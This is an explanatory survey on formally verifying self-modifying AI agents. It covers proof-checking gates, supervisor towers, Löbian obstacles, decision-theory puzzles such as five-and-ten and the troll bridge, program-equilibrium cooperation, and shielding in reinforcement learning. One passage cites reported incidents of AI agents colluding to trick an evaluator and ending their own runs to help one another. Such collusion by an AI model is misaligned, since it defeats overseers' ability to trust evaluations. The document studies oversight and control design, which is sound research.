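Another option is to have a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that however many supervisors are added, nobody can certify that the last one will stay a good supervisor. In his view, a supervisor has to be as expressive as the agent it audits, which makes it a general, self-modifying system that can't be certified either. He applies this argument to proposals such as debate, in which AI systems help people oversee more capable ones.

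Weaker supervisors can miss misbehaviour. He proves that if a checker tests an agent on only finitely many inputs, and approves it whenever it behaves correctly on them, then some sequence of versions passes every check while misbehaving on other inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone.

A proof checker avoids both problems. It reads two finite texts, the agent's program and a proof, and the proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The checker can be much simpler than the agent, because the agent does the hard work of finding the proof. It also doesn't need to modify itself, so the tower can end with a small fixed program that people can read.

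Gumbau Mezquita also points out that an agent may start acting before the check on its new version is finished. Designers can prevent this by keeping the old version in control until the check is done, though this causes some delay.

### Changing only with a proof

Suppose a fixed checker approves a change to an agent only when given a proof that the new version satisfies some invariant. Yudkowsky's induction over program versions then shows that every version satisfies the invariant, provided that the checker is sound, the first version satisfies the invariant, and nothing can change the agent without the checker's approval.

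The Milawa theorem prover already works like this. It starts from a kernel of about 2,000 lines, and users can replace its proof checker with a better one. As *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* explains, they must first prove that the new checker can only prove statements the initial checker could have proved. By repeating this, they get checkers that accept much larger proof steps, and Milawa still never proves anything false.

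Milawa also avoids the Löbian obstacle. Its users only have to show that anything the new checker accepts could also have been proved with the old one. They don't have to prove inside the system that everything the system proves is true. The proof that the original logic is sound was done outside the system, in HOL4.

This answers Gumbau Mezquita's claim that certified systems must stop changing, but a proof-checking gate still has to refuse some safe changes. A program could list every update the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list all the real improvements for the simple score above, because it would have to recognise every program that runs for ever without printing 1. *The Self-Improvement Problem* concludes that the gate misses infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a program could list every improvement by adding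 the missing ones to the list of accepted updates.

### How much does a cautious gate refuse?

A gate may refuse far more changes than logic requires. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a gate that approves any update close enough to a version already known to be safe. Suppose a robot's current controller keeps it at least 2 metres from every obstacle on a set of routes, and changing the controller's parameters by one unit moves its path by at most 4 metres. Any change smaller than half a unit is safe on those routes, and the gate refuses all larger changes, including any that are safe.

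Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, counting an update as unsafe if it made the model at least twice as bad at predicting text, by a standard measure. All 50 sampled updates inside the approved region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. The guarantee relied on an estimate of how quickly the model's performance could change. Every approved update stays close to the original model, so large improvements need a new proof around a new starting point.

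Scrivens also argues that if safe and unsafe updates can look alike, gates that classify updates by their features do much worse over many rounds than gates that require proofs. In one worked example, a classifying gate's false-approval rates may add up to at most 1 over a million rounds. If every proposed update is good, that gate would approve at most 87 of them on average. A proof-based gate that approves half of them would approve 500,000.

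This limit assumes the gate has the same kind of evidence in every round. A gate that can run more tests may do better. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of improvement with a statistical test and divides a fixed error budget among all the tests. With a total budget of 5 per cent, test k can have an error probability of 0.05/(k(k+1)), which is 2.5 per cent for the first test and about 0.8 per cent for the second. The chance of ever approving an update that isn't an improvement then stays below 5 per cent, however many tests there are.

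Later tests need more data, but not impossibly more. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 59,000 samples are enough to give the first test a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement on a 100-point scale, and about 249,000 are enough to give the millionth test the same chance.

The guarantee covers only the average score on a fixed kind of test. An update that raises the average but causes a disaster once in a billion runs still counts as an improvement. For safety, it would make more sense to require a proof that an update preserves the invariant, and to use statistics only to decide whether the update is worth having.

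### Can the agent rewrite the gate?

Wu and colleagues put the tests and the error budget where updates can't change them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that this is essential. They prove that a self-modifying program of the kind they study can rewrite any part of itself through some sequence of updates, including the code that protects an invariant, and conclude that only something outside the program can protect the invariant unconditionally.

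But the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every update. A sound gate inside the program could require proof that each new version keeps the gate, which would block the sequences of updates that remove it. A barrier outside the program is still useful against hardware faults and changes that bypass the gate.

Replacing the checker is harder if its logic may change too. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked towards a system that can replace all of itself, including the part that makes replacements, while always keeping a safety property. Their first method uses an extra axiom to show that everything an inner system proves is true. The inner system can't use that axiom again to trust a further system, so the Löbian obstacle returns. Designers can avoid this by fixing the logic at the start and requiring every later proof to use it.

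### What the invariant leaves out

Compilers, which translate programs into code that a computer can run, show both the strength and the weakness of this approach. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala imagines a compiler with a proof that its output always behaves like the program it was given. Since the compiler is a program, it can compile itself, and the proof applies to the result. By induction, it stays correct after any number of rounds, and it may become faster or use less memory. CakeML, a verified compiler, can already compile itself.

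The induction protects only what the specification covers. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list a user's messages in any order. The server could meet its specification and still choose an order that reveals what is in the boss's inbox. If the specification fixes the order, the server might reveal the same secret through its response time. A compiler that serves many users could leak their code in similar ways, and a proof that it preserves each program's outputs would not rule this out in any round.

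Chlipala suggests writing down a set of fixed behaviours that are all acceptable and letting the system choose one. The system can then surprise its makers only once, when it makes that choice. People know roughly what belongs in the set for an email server, but for a general-purpose agent they would have to describe acceptable behaviour in situations that nobody has thought of yet.

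## How does an agent's decision rule affect what can be proved?

An agent's decision rule is how it chooses among its options, and it usually involves claims about actions the agent won't take. The robot in the off-switch game, for example, waits for its owner because felling the tree at once would score less. Its designers can't prove that it waits unless they can say exactly what "would score less" means for an action the robot never takes.

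Working out the outcome of each action is easy when the agent is outside the world it reasons about. The designers write the outcome as a function of the action and try each action in turn. It gets harder when the world model includes the agent's own program, as it must for the physical agents that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out to describe. Such an agent may be able to predict its own actions. If it can prove that it won't fell the tree, then it can also prove "if I fell the tree, I get 1,000", because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A similar problem arises with probabilities, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 when the agent is certain that it won't do A.

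### Taking 5 when 10 is available

Vladimir Slepnev gave a precise model of an agent that reasons about itself. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes this agent, which knows its own program and the world's and searches a formal system F for theorems of the form "if I do a, I get u". Once it has a theorem for each action, it takes the action with the highest u.

In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent can take either $5 or $10. Demski and Garrabrant's version looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. If the search runs out, it takes the 10. It seems that no such proof could exist, but let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Then:

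1. Suppose F proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds a suitable proof and takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
4. So if F proves P, then P is true. F can establish this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves P.

So the agent takes the 5, and every theorem it relied on is true. Thinking for longer won't correct the mistake, and experience won't either, because the agent never takes the 10.

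The example looks contrived because the agent needs a proof only to take the 5. An agent that treats both actions alike and tries short proofs first will take the 10 here, because the honest proof is very short. But Slepnev showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that this protection can fail. If the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

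Fallenstein (2013) explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent avoids the problem if it acts only on a proof that its action achieves a fixed goal. The agent takes the action that the proof is about, so the condition in the proof is true. The problem arises when an agent compares actions. Fallenstein describes one such agent, a "meliorizer", which has a fallback action and abandons it only after proving that another action is better.

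That rule can be disastrous, though it sounds cautious. Suppose a cart is so close to the wall that accelerating would cause a crash, worth −100. Its fallback is to brake, worth 0. Let P be "if I accelerate, I get −100, and if I brake, I get −1,000". The five steps work as before, so a cart that acts on any such proof, and searches for long enough, drives into the wall. A cart that accelerates only after proving that accelerating causes no crash stays safe, provided that everything F proves is true.

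### Playing chicken with the proof

The usual repair comes from Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If F proves only true statements, it can't prove that the agent will avoid any particular action, because the agent would then take that action and make the statement false. The spurious argument therefore fails.

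Benson-Tilsen proved that, for one class of simple agents, no other approach is guaranteed to work. These agents can find out whether F proves any given statement, and they check the possible payoffs of each action in a known order. If F proved that the agent won't take an action, F would also prove that the action yields each possible payoff, and the agent would record whichever payoff it checked first. An agent choosing between 5 and 10 ends up taking the 5 if it first checks whether taking the 5 yields 5 and whether taking the 10 yields 0. The only order that always leads to the best action starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. The agent would then rate any action that F had ruled out at least as highly as every other action, which has the same effect as Nesov's rule.

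The repair makes safety harder to prove. If one of the actions is to drive at the wall, designers can't prove in F that the agent won't take it, because the agent would find the proof and then drive at the wall. They need a stronger system, for instance one that assumes everything F proves is true. If the agent's search has a time limit, a proof in F may exist, but only if it is too long for the agent to find.

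### The troll bridge

Nesov's rule also has a problem of its own, which *Troll Bridge* illustrates with results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay off it, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and F is inconsistent, and the agent then gets −10. Suppose the agent crosses only if it proves that crossing pays 10, and let Q be "if I cross, I get −10". Then F can reason as follows:

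1. Suppose F proves Q and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent must have proved that crossing pays 10. With Q, this means F proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. F can also prove that the agent does cross, by following its program. So F is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if F proves Q, then Q is true, and by Löb's theorem F proves Q.

The agent stays off the bridge. This is defensible, since F can't prove its own consistency, but the agent is certain that the bridge would explode when it should be unsure.

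In a probabilistic version, this becomes a clear mistake. The agent now maximises expected payoff, but crosses at once if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent concludes by a similar argument that the bridge would explode if it crossed. It refuses to cross even if the payoff is −0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing. An agent that learns by logical induction might cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument and stop, so its record would be a poor guide to its future behaviour.

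Few environments contain anything like the troll, which punishes an agent for the reasoning behind its choice. The five-and-ten problem is more worrying because it requires only an agent that reasons about itself and compares its options.

### Programs that read each other

One software agent can inspect another, so its choice may depend on what it can prove about the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other does.

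Critch's FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. When two FairBots meet, both searches succeed if k is large enough, even though each FairBot seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict this outcome, including himself, all got it wrong at first.

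In fact, they cooperate if k is large enough. Write □ₖp(k) for "F proves p(k) in at most k symbols". In the form needed here, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem states that

if F proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then F proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". If a proof of p(k) fits within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. F can prove this from the code, so the theorem applies. The resulting proof fits within the limit because a single proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to one value adds little more than the digits of k, and there are only 13 digits when k is a trillion.

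Earlier cooperative programs compared source code and cooperated only with exact copies, so even an extra comment in the other program's code made them defect. FairBot can cooperate with programs written quite differently, if they too respond to proof of cooperation.

### What proofs about single agents leave out

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) compared this program, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with its opposite, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. They proved that CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates. However, two CUPODs with a large enough limit both defect, because Löb's theorem makes a prediction of defection self-fulfilling.

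The theorem about the single CUPOD still holds, since neither program defected against a cooperator. In general, if an agent never takes a certain action, whatever the other agents do, it won't take that action in a group either. But proofs about individual agents may not establish what the group does together, and guarantees that rely on assumptions about the surroundings can fail when those assumptions are false. The cart's world model contains a wall but no other traffic, so two carts with valid proofs can still collide with each other.

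A designer may also want to prevent cooperation. If one AI has to report another's misconduct, and both do better by keeping quiet, then mutual cooperation is collusion. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

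Real agents rarely see each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues let each program receive only partial evidence about its opponent. They proved that this evidence does not change which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own program, if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. The result does not cover random choices between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is then stable, which rules out collusion as a stable outcome. Designers can therefore let agents learn a good deal about each other, provided that none of it reveals how they will act. The theorem does not limit what a human overseer may read.

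They also ran simulations with eight simple programs, measuring transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the evidence removes. In one set, programs cooperated if they were at least 80 per cent confident of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. Every stable outcome was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. The same change occurred at 0.14 when programs needed only 50 per cent confidence, and only at full transparency when they needed certainty.

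The sharp threshold depends on an unproved assumption about whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search will fail. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but not at a single threshold. The simulated programs are also far simpler than any language model.

The same work corrected a mistake about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had asked, as an easy exercise, what happens when DIMCID plays an unconditional cooperator, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. As in the five-and-ten problem, a proof that DIMCID will defect makes "I cooperate" false, so the if-then statement is true whatever the opponent does.

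### What each decision theory lets a designer prove

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause if someone set it from outside. Every action then has a definite outcome, including those the agent never takes, so the five-and-ten problem disappears. A forum post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, suggests a similar fix. One commenter agreed that it works for this problem, but warned that it might fail on others that proof-based agents were meant to solve.

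If an agent follows a causal decision rule, designers can derive its choice from its beliefs about causes and effects. They can also prove that it loses to some predictors. In an example from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3, it values each at $1, so it agrees to play and loses $1 every round. Casper adds that a causal agent would choose to rewrite itself to do better in some dealings with predictors, so a proof about its original rule may stop applying to it.

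An agent that uses evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. A proof about its behaviour therefore has to cover all the correlations the agent believes in, and Casper warns that misleading training data could make it do almost anything. The agent also faces the 0/0 problem. Leaving it slightly uncertain about what it will do makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to end badly, whatever is there. Forcing the agent to try every action at random now and then would give it real evidence, but its designers could no longer prove that it never takes a dangerous action.

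Slepnev's agent was an attempt to make updateless decision theory precise. For an agent that uses this theory, designers can prove that its policy is the best one according to the agent's original probabilities, even when others predict the agent. Under strong assumptions, the tiling theorem also shows that the agent has no motive to change its decision rule. But the agent's behaviour in one situation can depend on situations that never arise.

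Demski and Garrabrant show this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card would cost her nothing. But if she always showed low cards, Bob would know that any hidden card was high, and she would lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card. To prove anything about what she does with low cards, a designer also has to model the high ones. An updateless agent's original probabilities must also cover every situation in advance, which is unrealistic for an agent that has to think of new possibilities.

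### When the action rule is fixed

Most engineers can ignore these problems. The cart's proof takes the agent's rule as given and covers the runs it produces, so it doesn't depend on what the cart would have gained by doing something else. Even the agent that takes the 5 is easy to verify, since running its program proves that it takes the 5. The mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't affect the verifier's reasoning. Designers who want to compare rules can put different programs in the agent's place and see what each one earns. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers if the world responds only to the agent's action.

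These arguments don't apply to a typical reinforcement learner either, which learns from rewards and proves nothing about itself. Demski and Garrabrant say they aren't worried about intelligent machines getting stuck this way. They study the five-and-ten problem because it exposes a gap in the theory of choice. Casper sees no reason to assume that advanced AI systems will follow a single decision theory.

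This is a good answer for a controller with a fixed formula or filter. It is weaker for an agent that plans by reasoning about its own choices, if its designers rely on that reasoning to keep it safe. Even when agents follow fixed rules, it can be hard to predict what happens when they meet. For example, DUPOC and CUPOD are each only about five lines long. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD and CUPOD would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026.

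## What becomes provable when the domain and the resources are restricted?

Restricting an agent or its surroundings can turn a question that no algorithm can answer into one that a computer can answer in under a second. The cart agent that defeats every supposedly perfect verifier simulates an arbitrary program P for as long as P runs, with as much memory as P needs. A real machine has limited time and memory, so its safety is decidable in principle. Whether the calculation is practical depends on which restrictions apply, and some help much less than they seem to.

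### What each restriction buys

Limited memory makes halting decidable. A program with M bits of memory, including the bits that track its place in the code, has at most 2^M states. If it takes no input and is still running after 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so a verifier never has to run it for longer than that. The limit is about a million steps for 20 bits but about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for a single kilobyte, so a decidable question can still be infeasible to answer in practice.

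A limit on running time is even simpler to use. If an agent must stop within T steps, anyone can find out what it does on a given input by running it. The remaining problem is that there may be too many inputs to test them all.

If the world is finite too, a verifier can search every combination of world state and agent memory. If the agent has 10 bits of memory, the cart's 50,000 states become about 51 million combinations. A laptop can handle that many, but each extra bit doubles the number. Agents without memory, which respond only to the current state, are the easiest to check. Twenty steps with three possible outcomes each produce about 3.5 billion histories, and an agent that remembers everything may act differently after each one. An agent without memory does the same thing after every history that leads to a given state, so the verifier has to check that state only once.

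Limiting an agent's actions doesn't by itself make safety decidable. The halting argument works for the cart agent, which has only three actions. A short list helps because a verifier can check every action, and a filter like the cart's can then block the unsafe ones.

The halting argument also still applies if self-modification is banned, since a fixed program can simulate P. The ban does save work later, because a proof about the program continues to apply to the agent and nobody has to prove anything about its successors.

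### Agents that always halt

Melo and colleagues, who proved that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, propose building only agents that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it has finitely many layers, each performing a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the input has L bits, a verifier can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge, the function that marks outputs as acceptable or not, to each output. Melo and colleagues call the resulting problem "decidable, though intractable".

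A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases nearer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2 to the power of a million. At a billion billion checks per second, 2⁸⁰ cases would take two weeks. (There are cheaper ways to verify a network than trying every input.)

Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. But if an agent calls the model in an outer loop, every call can end while the agent runs forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole agent that forces it into a final state. They also consider giving the agent a utility function with a penalty that grows over time. If the reward is never above 100 and the penalty at step t is e^(0.01t), the agent's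 utility is always negative after step 460. The counter is the better safeguard because it stops the agent even if the agent misjudges its utility.

Melo and colleagues' other idea avoids the 2^L checks. The judge examines each output as the agent produces it, and if it rejects one, the system sends a default answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output then passes, but each one requires a call to the judge, and some are useless default answers. This works for any model that halts, and some run-time checks on language-model agents follow the same principle. Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is writing the judge. They also accept that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee that the model is aligned.

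### All finite systems at once

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting attention to finite, halting machines only moves the problem elsewhere. He uses a theorem, published by Boris Trakhtenbrot in 1950, that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the states of a machine and the transitions that link them.

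The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program P, one can write a sentence describing a complete record of P's run as a grid with one row per time step. The first row shows the starting position, each later row follows from the previous one by P's rules, and P has halted in some row. If P halts after 1,000 steps, a grid of about 1,000 rows fits the description. If P never halts, no finite grid fits it, so "there is no such record" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually list this one, confirming that P never halts. Running P would eventually show if it does halt, so doing both would solve the halting problem.

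Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, though an exhaustive search can certify one fixed system. He thinks a general agent needs a certificate that covers all finite hardware, because it may rewrite itself into a different finite system.

The theorem is a weaker obstacle to verifying self-modifying agents than he suggests. A computer keeps its program in the same memory as its data. If the machine has M bits in total, its 2^M states include every program it could rewrite itself into, so an exhaustive check of that machine covers them all. The agent can escape the check only by acquiring more hardware, and even then, a firm limit on its total hardware leaves finitely many cases.

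His objection about computing time is harder to answer. For some specifications, every known checking method takes exponential time in the worst case, even on a finite system. He gives the example of chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Working backwards from the final positions would settle every one of them, but no computer could ever finish. He derives a "trilemma" from results like this, under which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. The derivation assumes, as most computer scientists do, that these problems have no fast solution.

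Designers can avoid the worst cases by choosing what they build, as they can with Rice's theorem. Many useful systems have safety rules that are much simpler than good play in chess.

### A tank that any policy can run

Suppose a tank holds a whole number of units and must stay between 1 and 9. At each step the agent adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. Customers then take 0, 1 or 2, and a gauge records the new level. The agent doesn't know the demand in advance, so an addition is safe only if it keeps the level in range for all three demands. So the level must be between 3 and 9 after the addition, before customers take anything.

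| Level | Safe additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 to 6 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| 7 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 8 | 0 or 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

A computer can find this table by checking every combination of 9 levels, 4 additions and 3 demands, at most 108 checks. Every level has a safe addition, and every safe addition leads back to a level in the table. By induction, a tank that starts between 1 and 9 stays in that range forever if the agent follows the table.

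A shield can enforce the table, as the filter did for the cart's driver. It lets through any addition that the table allows and replaces any other with an allowed one, so the same 108 checks cover every policy, even that of a barely trained neural network. The shield blocks only 9 of the 36 combinations of level and addition.

The argument also works for a tank whose upper limit is any whole number from 3 upwards. If the level is below 3, the agent tops it up to 3, and otherwise it adds nothing. This short proof covers infinitely many finite systems, which is consistent with Trakhtenbrot's theorem because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence.

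Limiting what the agent can do can make safety impossible. If the inflow is capped at 1 unit per step, no policy can keep this tank safe, because a steady demand of 2 drains it faster than the inflow can fill it. Level 1 becomes unsafe because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Level 2 then becomes unsafe because adding 1 and losing 2 leads to level 1, and the same reasoning rules out each level up to 7. When only levels 8 and 9 remain, staying among them after a demand of 2 would require filling the tank to 10 first, so they are ruled out too, and the safe set is empty after eight rounds. A cap of 2 would do no harm, since no level needs more inflow than that.

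The capped tank also shows a weakness in output filters. At level 2, a judge that checks one step ahead accepts adding 1 unit, because the level can't fall below 1 in that step. But the level may fall to exactly 1, where no output is acceptable and there is no safe default to send. The judge has to identify the states from which safety can no longer be guaranteed, and it can't do this by checking single outputs.

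Finally, suppose that a new customer raises the original tank's maximum demand to 3, but nobody tells the designers. At level 3 the shield still permits adding nothing, so if the agent does that and the customers take 3, the tank runs dry. The theorem is still true of the old model, but that model no longer describes the tank. If the designers had known, they could have repeated the search with 144 checks and found that every level still has a safe addition. The only changes to the table would be that adding 2 at level 1, adding 1 at level 2 and adding nothing at level 3 become unsafe.

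### Building shields automatically

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a general method for computing such shields for agents that learn from rewards. The designers supply a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, which is a rough finite model containing only what matters for safety. The method treats safety as a game between the agent and the environment, which the environment wins if the specification is violated. The computer first marks every state that violates the specification as lost. It then marks every state from which the environment can reach a lost state whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the "winning region", and the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to stay inside it. The same procedure, applied to the capped tank, left the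 winning region empty.

Alshiekh and colleagues also use a tank, but with a rule that depends on the past. Their tank holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield is computed from a game with 602 states. It prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres and overfill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could remove 3.

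The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or after it and replace unsafe choices. A shield placed after the agent works even with a finished policy that was never designed for one, but it may have to stay there permanently. If the agent proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe action that replaced it, the reward gives it no incentive to stop.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the specification and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the abstraction allows could then lead to a violation that no later action could prevent. Both results hold only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If it does something the abstraction rules out, such as making an unannounced demand of 3, the agent wins the game by definition, and the shield guarantees nothing from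 then on.

In the experiments, building the shields took two seconds or less for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shield made no difference to how well the agent learned to score.

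### When the states multiply

Six of the small tanks together have 9⁶ = 531,441 joint safe states. Checking every joint addition against every joint demand would take 108⁶ checks, or about 1.6 trillion. If the tanks don't affect each other, six separate shields are enough, and they need only 648 checks in total. The joint check is needed when the tanks share something, such as a pump.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that traditional methods often fail beyond about 10,000 states when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Its method divides the state space into regions with few connections between them, builds a smaller shield for each, and handles problems about a hundred times larger. The shielded agents never violated the specification, even while learning.

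Splitting a shield can rule out useful actions. Suppose two tanks share a pump that delivers at most 4 units per step. If each tank has its own limit of 2, the pump is never overloaded and neither controller needs to know what the other is doing. But when both tanks are at level 4, sending 3 units to one and 1 to the other would also be safe, and the separate limits forbid it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that separate shields exclude joint actions that are safe only if the agents coordinate, so they are usually stricter than one central shield.

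### Proofs about continuous motion

Most physical quantities vary continuously, so no search can list every position and speed of a train. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells and solves the safety game on the cells. The tool is fully automatic, but it uses simulations to approximate answers that are too hard to compute exactly. Simulations can miss a dangerous path, so this approach is convenient but gives less certainty than a proof.

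The computer scientist André Platzer developed a logic, called differential dynamic logic, for proving such claims from the equations of motion. It deals with hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with separate decisions by a controller. A typical claim has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Ctrl is the controller's decision, Plant is the motion that follows until the next decision, and the star stands for any number of repetitions. The formula means that if Init holds at the start, Safe holds after every possible run.

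Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and the controller decides again after at most T seconds. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2B, which plays the same role as v(v−1)/2 did for the cart. The invariant is

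x + v²/2B ≤ e

The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if the invariant would still hold after T seconds of acceleration. For example, suppose the braking rate B is 1 metre per second squared, the acceleration A is 0.5 metres per second squared, and T is 2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the train needs 200 metres to stop. Accelerating for 2 seconds would take it 41 metres further and bring it to 21 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes 220.5 metres. The train may therefore accelerate only if at least 261.5 metres of track remain.

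The proof takes a few lines. While the train brakes, x grows at rate v and v²/2B shrinks at rate v, so their sum stays constant. While it accelerates, the sum grows and is largest at the end of the interval, but the test before accelerating ensures that it is still at most e then. So the invariant always holds, and since x is never greater than the sum, the train never passes e. The proof covers every position and speed, and all positive values of A, B and T.

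Because this controller doesn't specify which permitted action to take, it is easy to turn into a shield. A learning agent can choose when to accelerate, whether for speed, comfort or energy savings, and the shield makes it brake whenever the test fails.

### What the guarantee costs

A shield must be very restrictive when its designers know little about the environment. If they know only that the train's brakes deliver at least 0.5 metres per second squared, the shield must allow 400 metres for stopping from 20 metres per second. If measurements on the track raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it needs only 250. Feng and colleagues therefore let the shield loosen its restrictions as the agent gathers measurements. The measurements are noisy, so each new estimate carries a small risk of being wrong, and the shield deducts that risk from a fixed allowance ε. They proved that the whole run is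 safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the shield has used up the allowance, it stops updating its estimates and keeps the restrictions it has at that point.

They trained agents in five simulated settings with no shield, with their adaptive shield, and with a fixed shield that never learns. The scores below are average total rewards after training. Each task uses a different scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

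| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisier sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding collisions | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

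Neither kind of shielded agent crashed during or after training. Compared with the unshielded agent, the adaptive shield lowered performance by 1.3 points on the hill and hardly at all for the aircraft. The fixed shield lowered it far more in every task, so most of the loss came from ignorance about the environment and relatively little from the safety requirement. The robot, for example, has to find a bridge in the dark, and a shield that never learns where the bridge is will never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

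The absence of crashes fits the theorem. The aircraft's allowed crash risk was one in ten million per episode, or one in a thousand over 10,000 episodes. But the simulations also met the shields' assumptions, so they couldn't have revealed a mistake in those assumptions.

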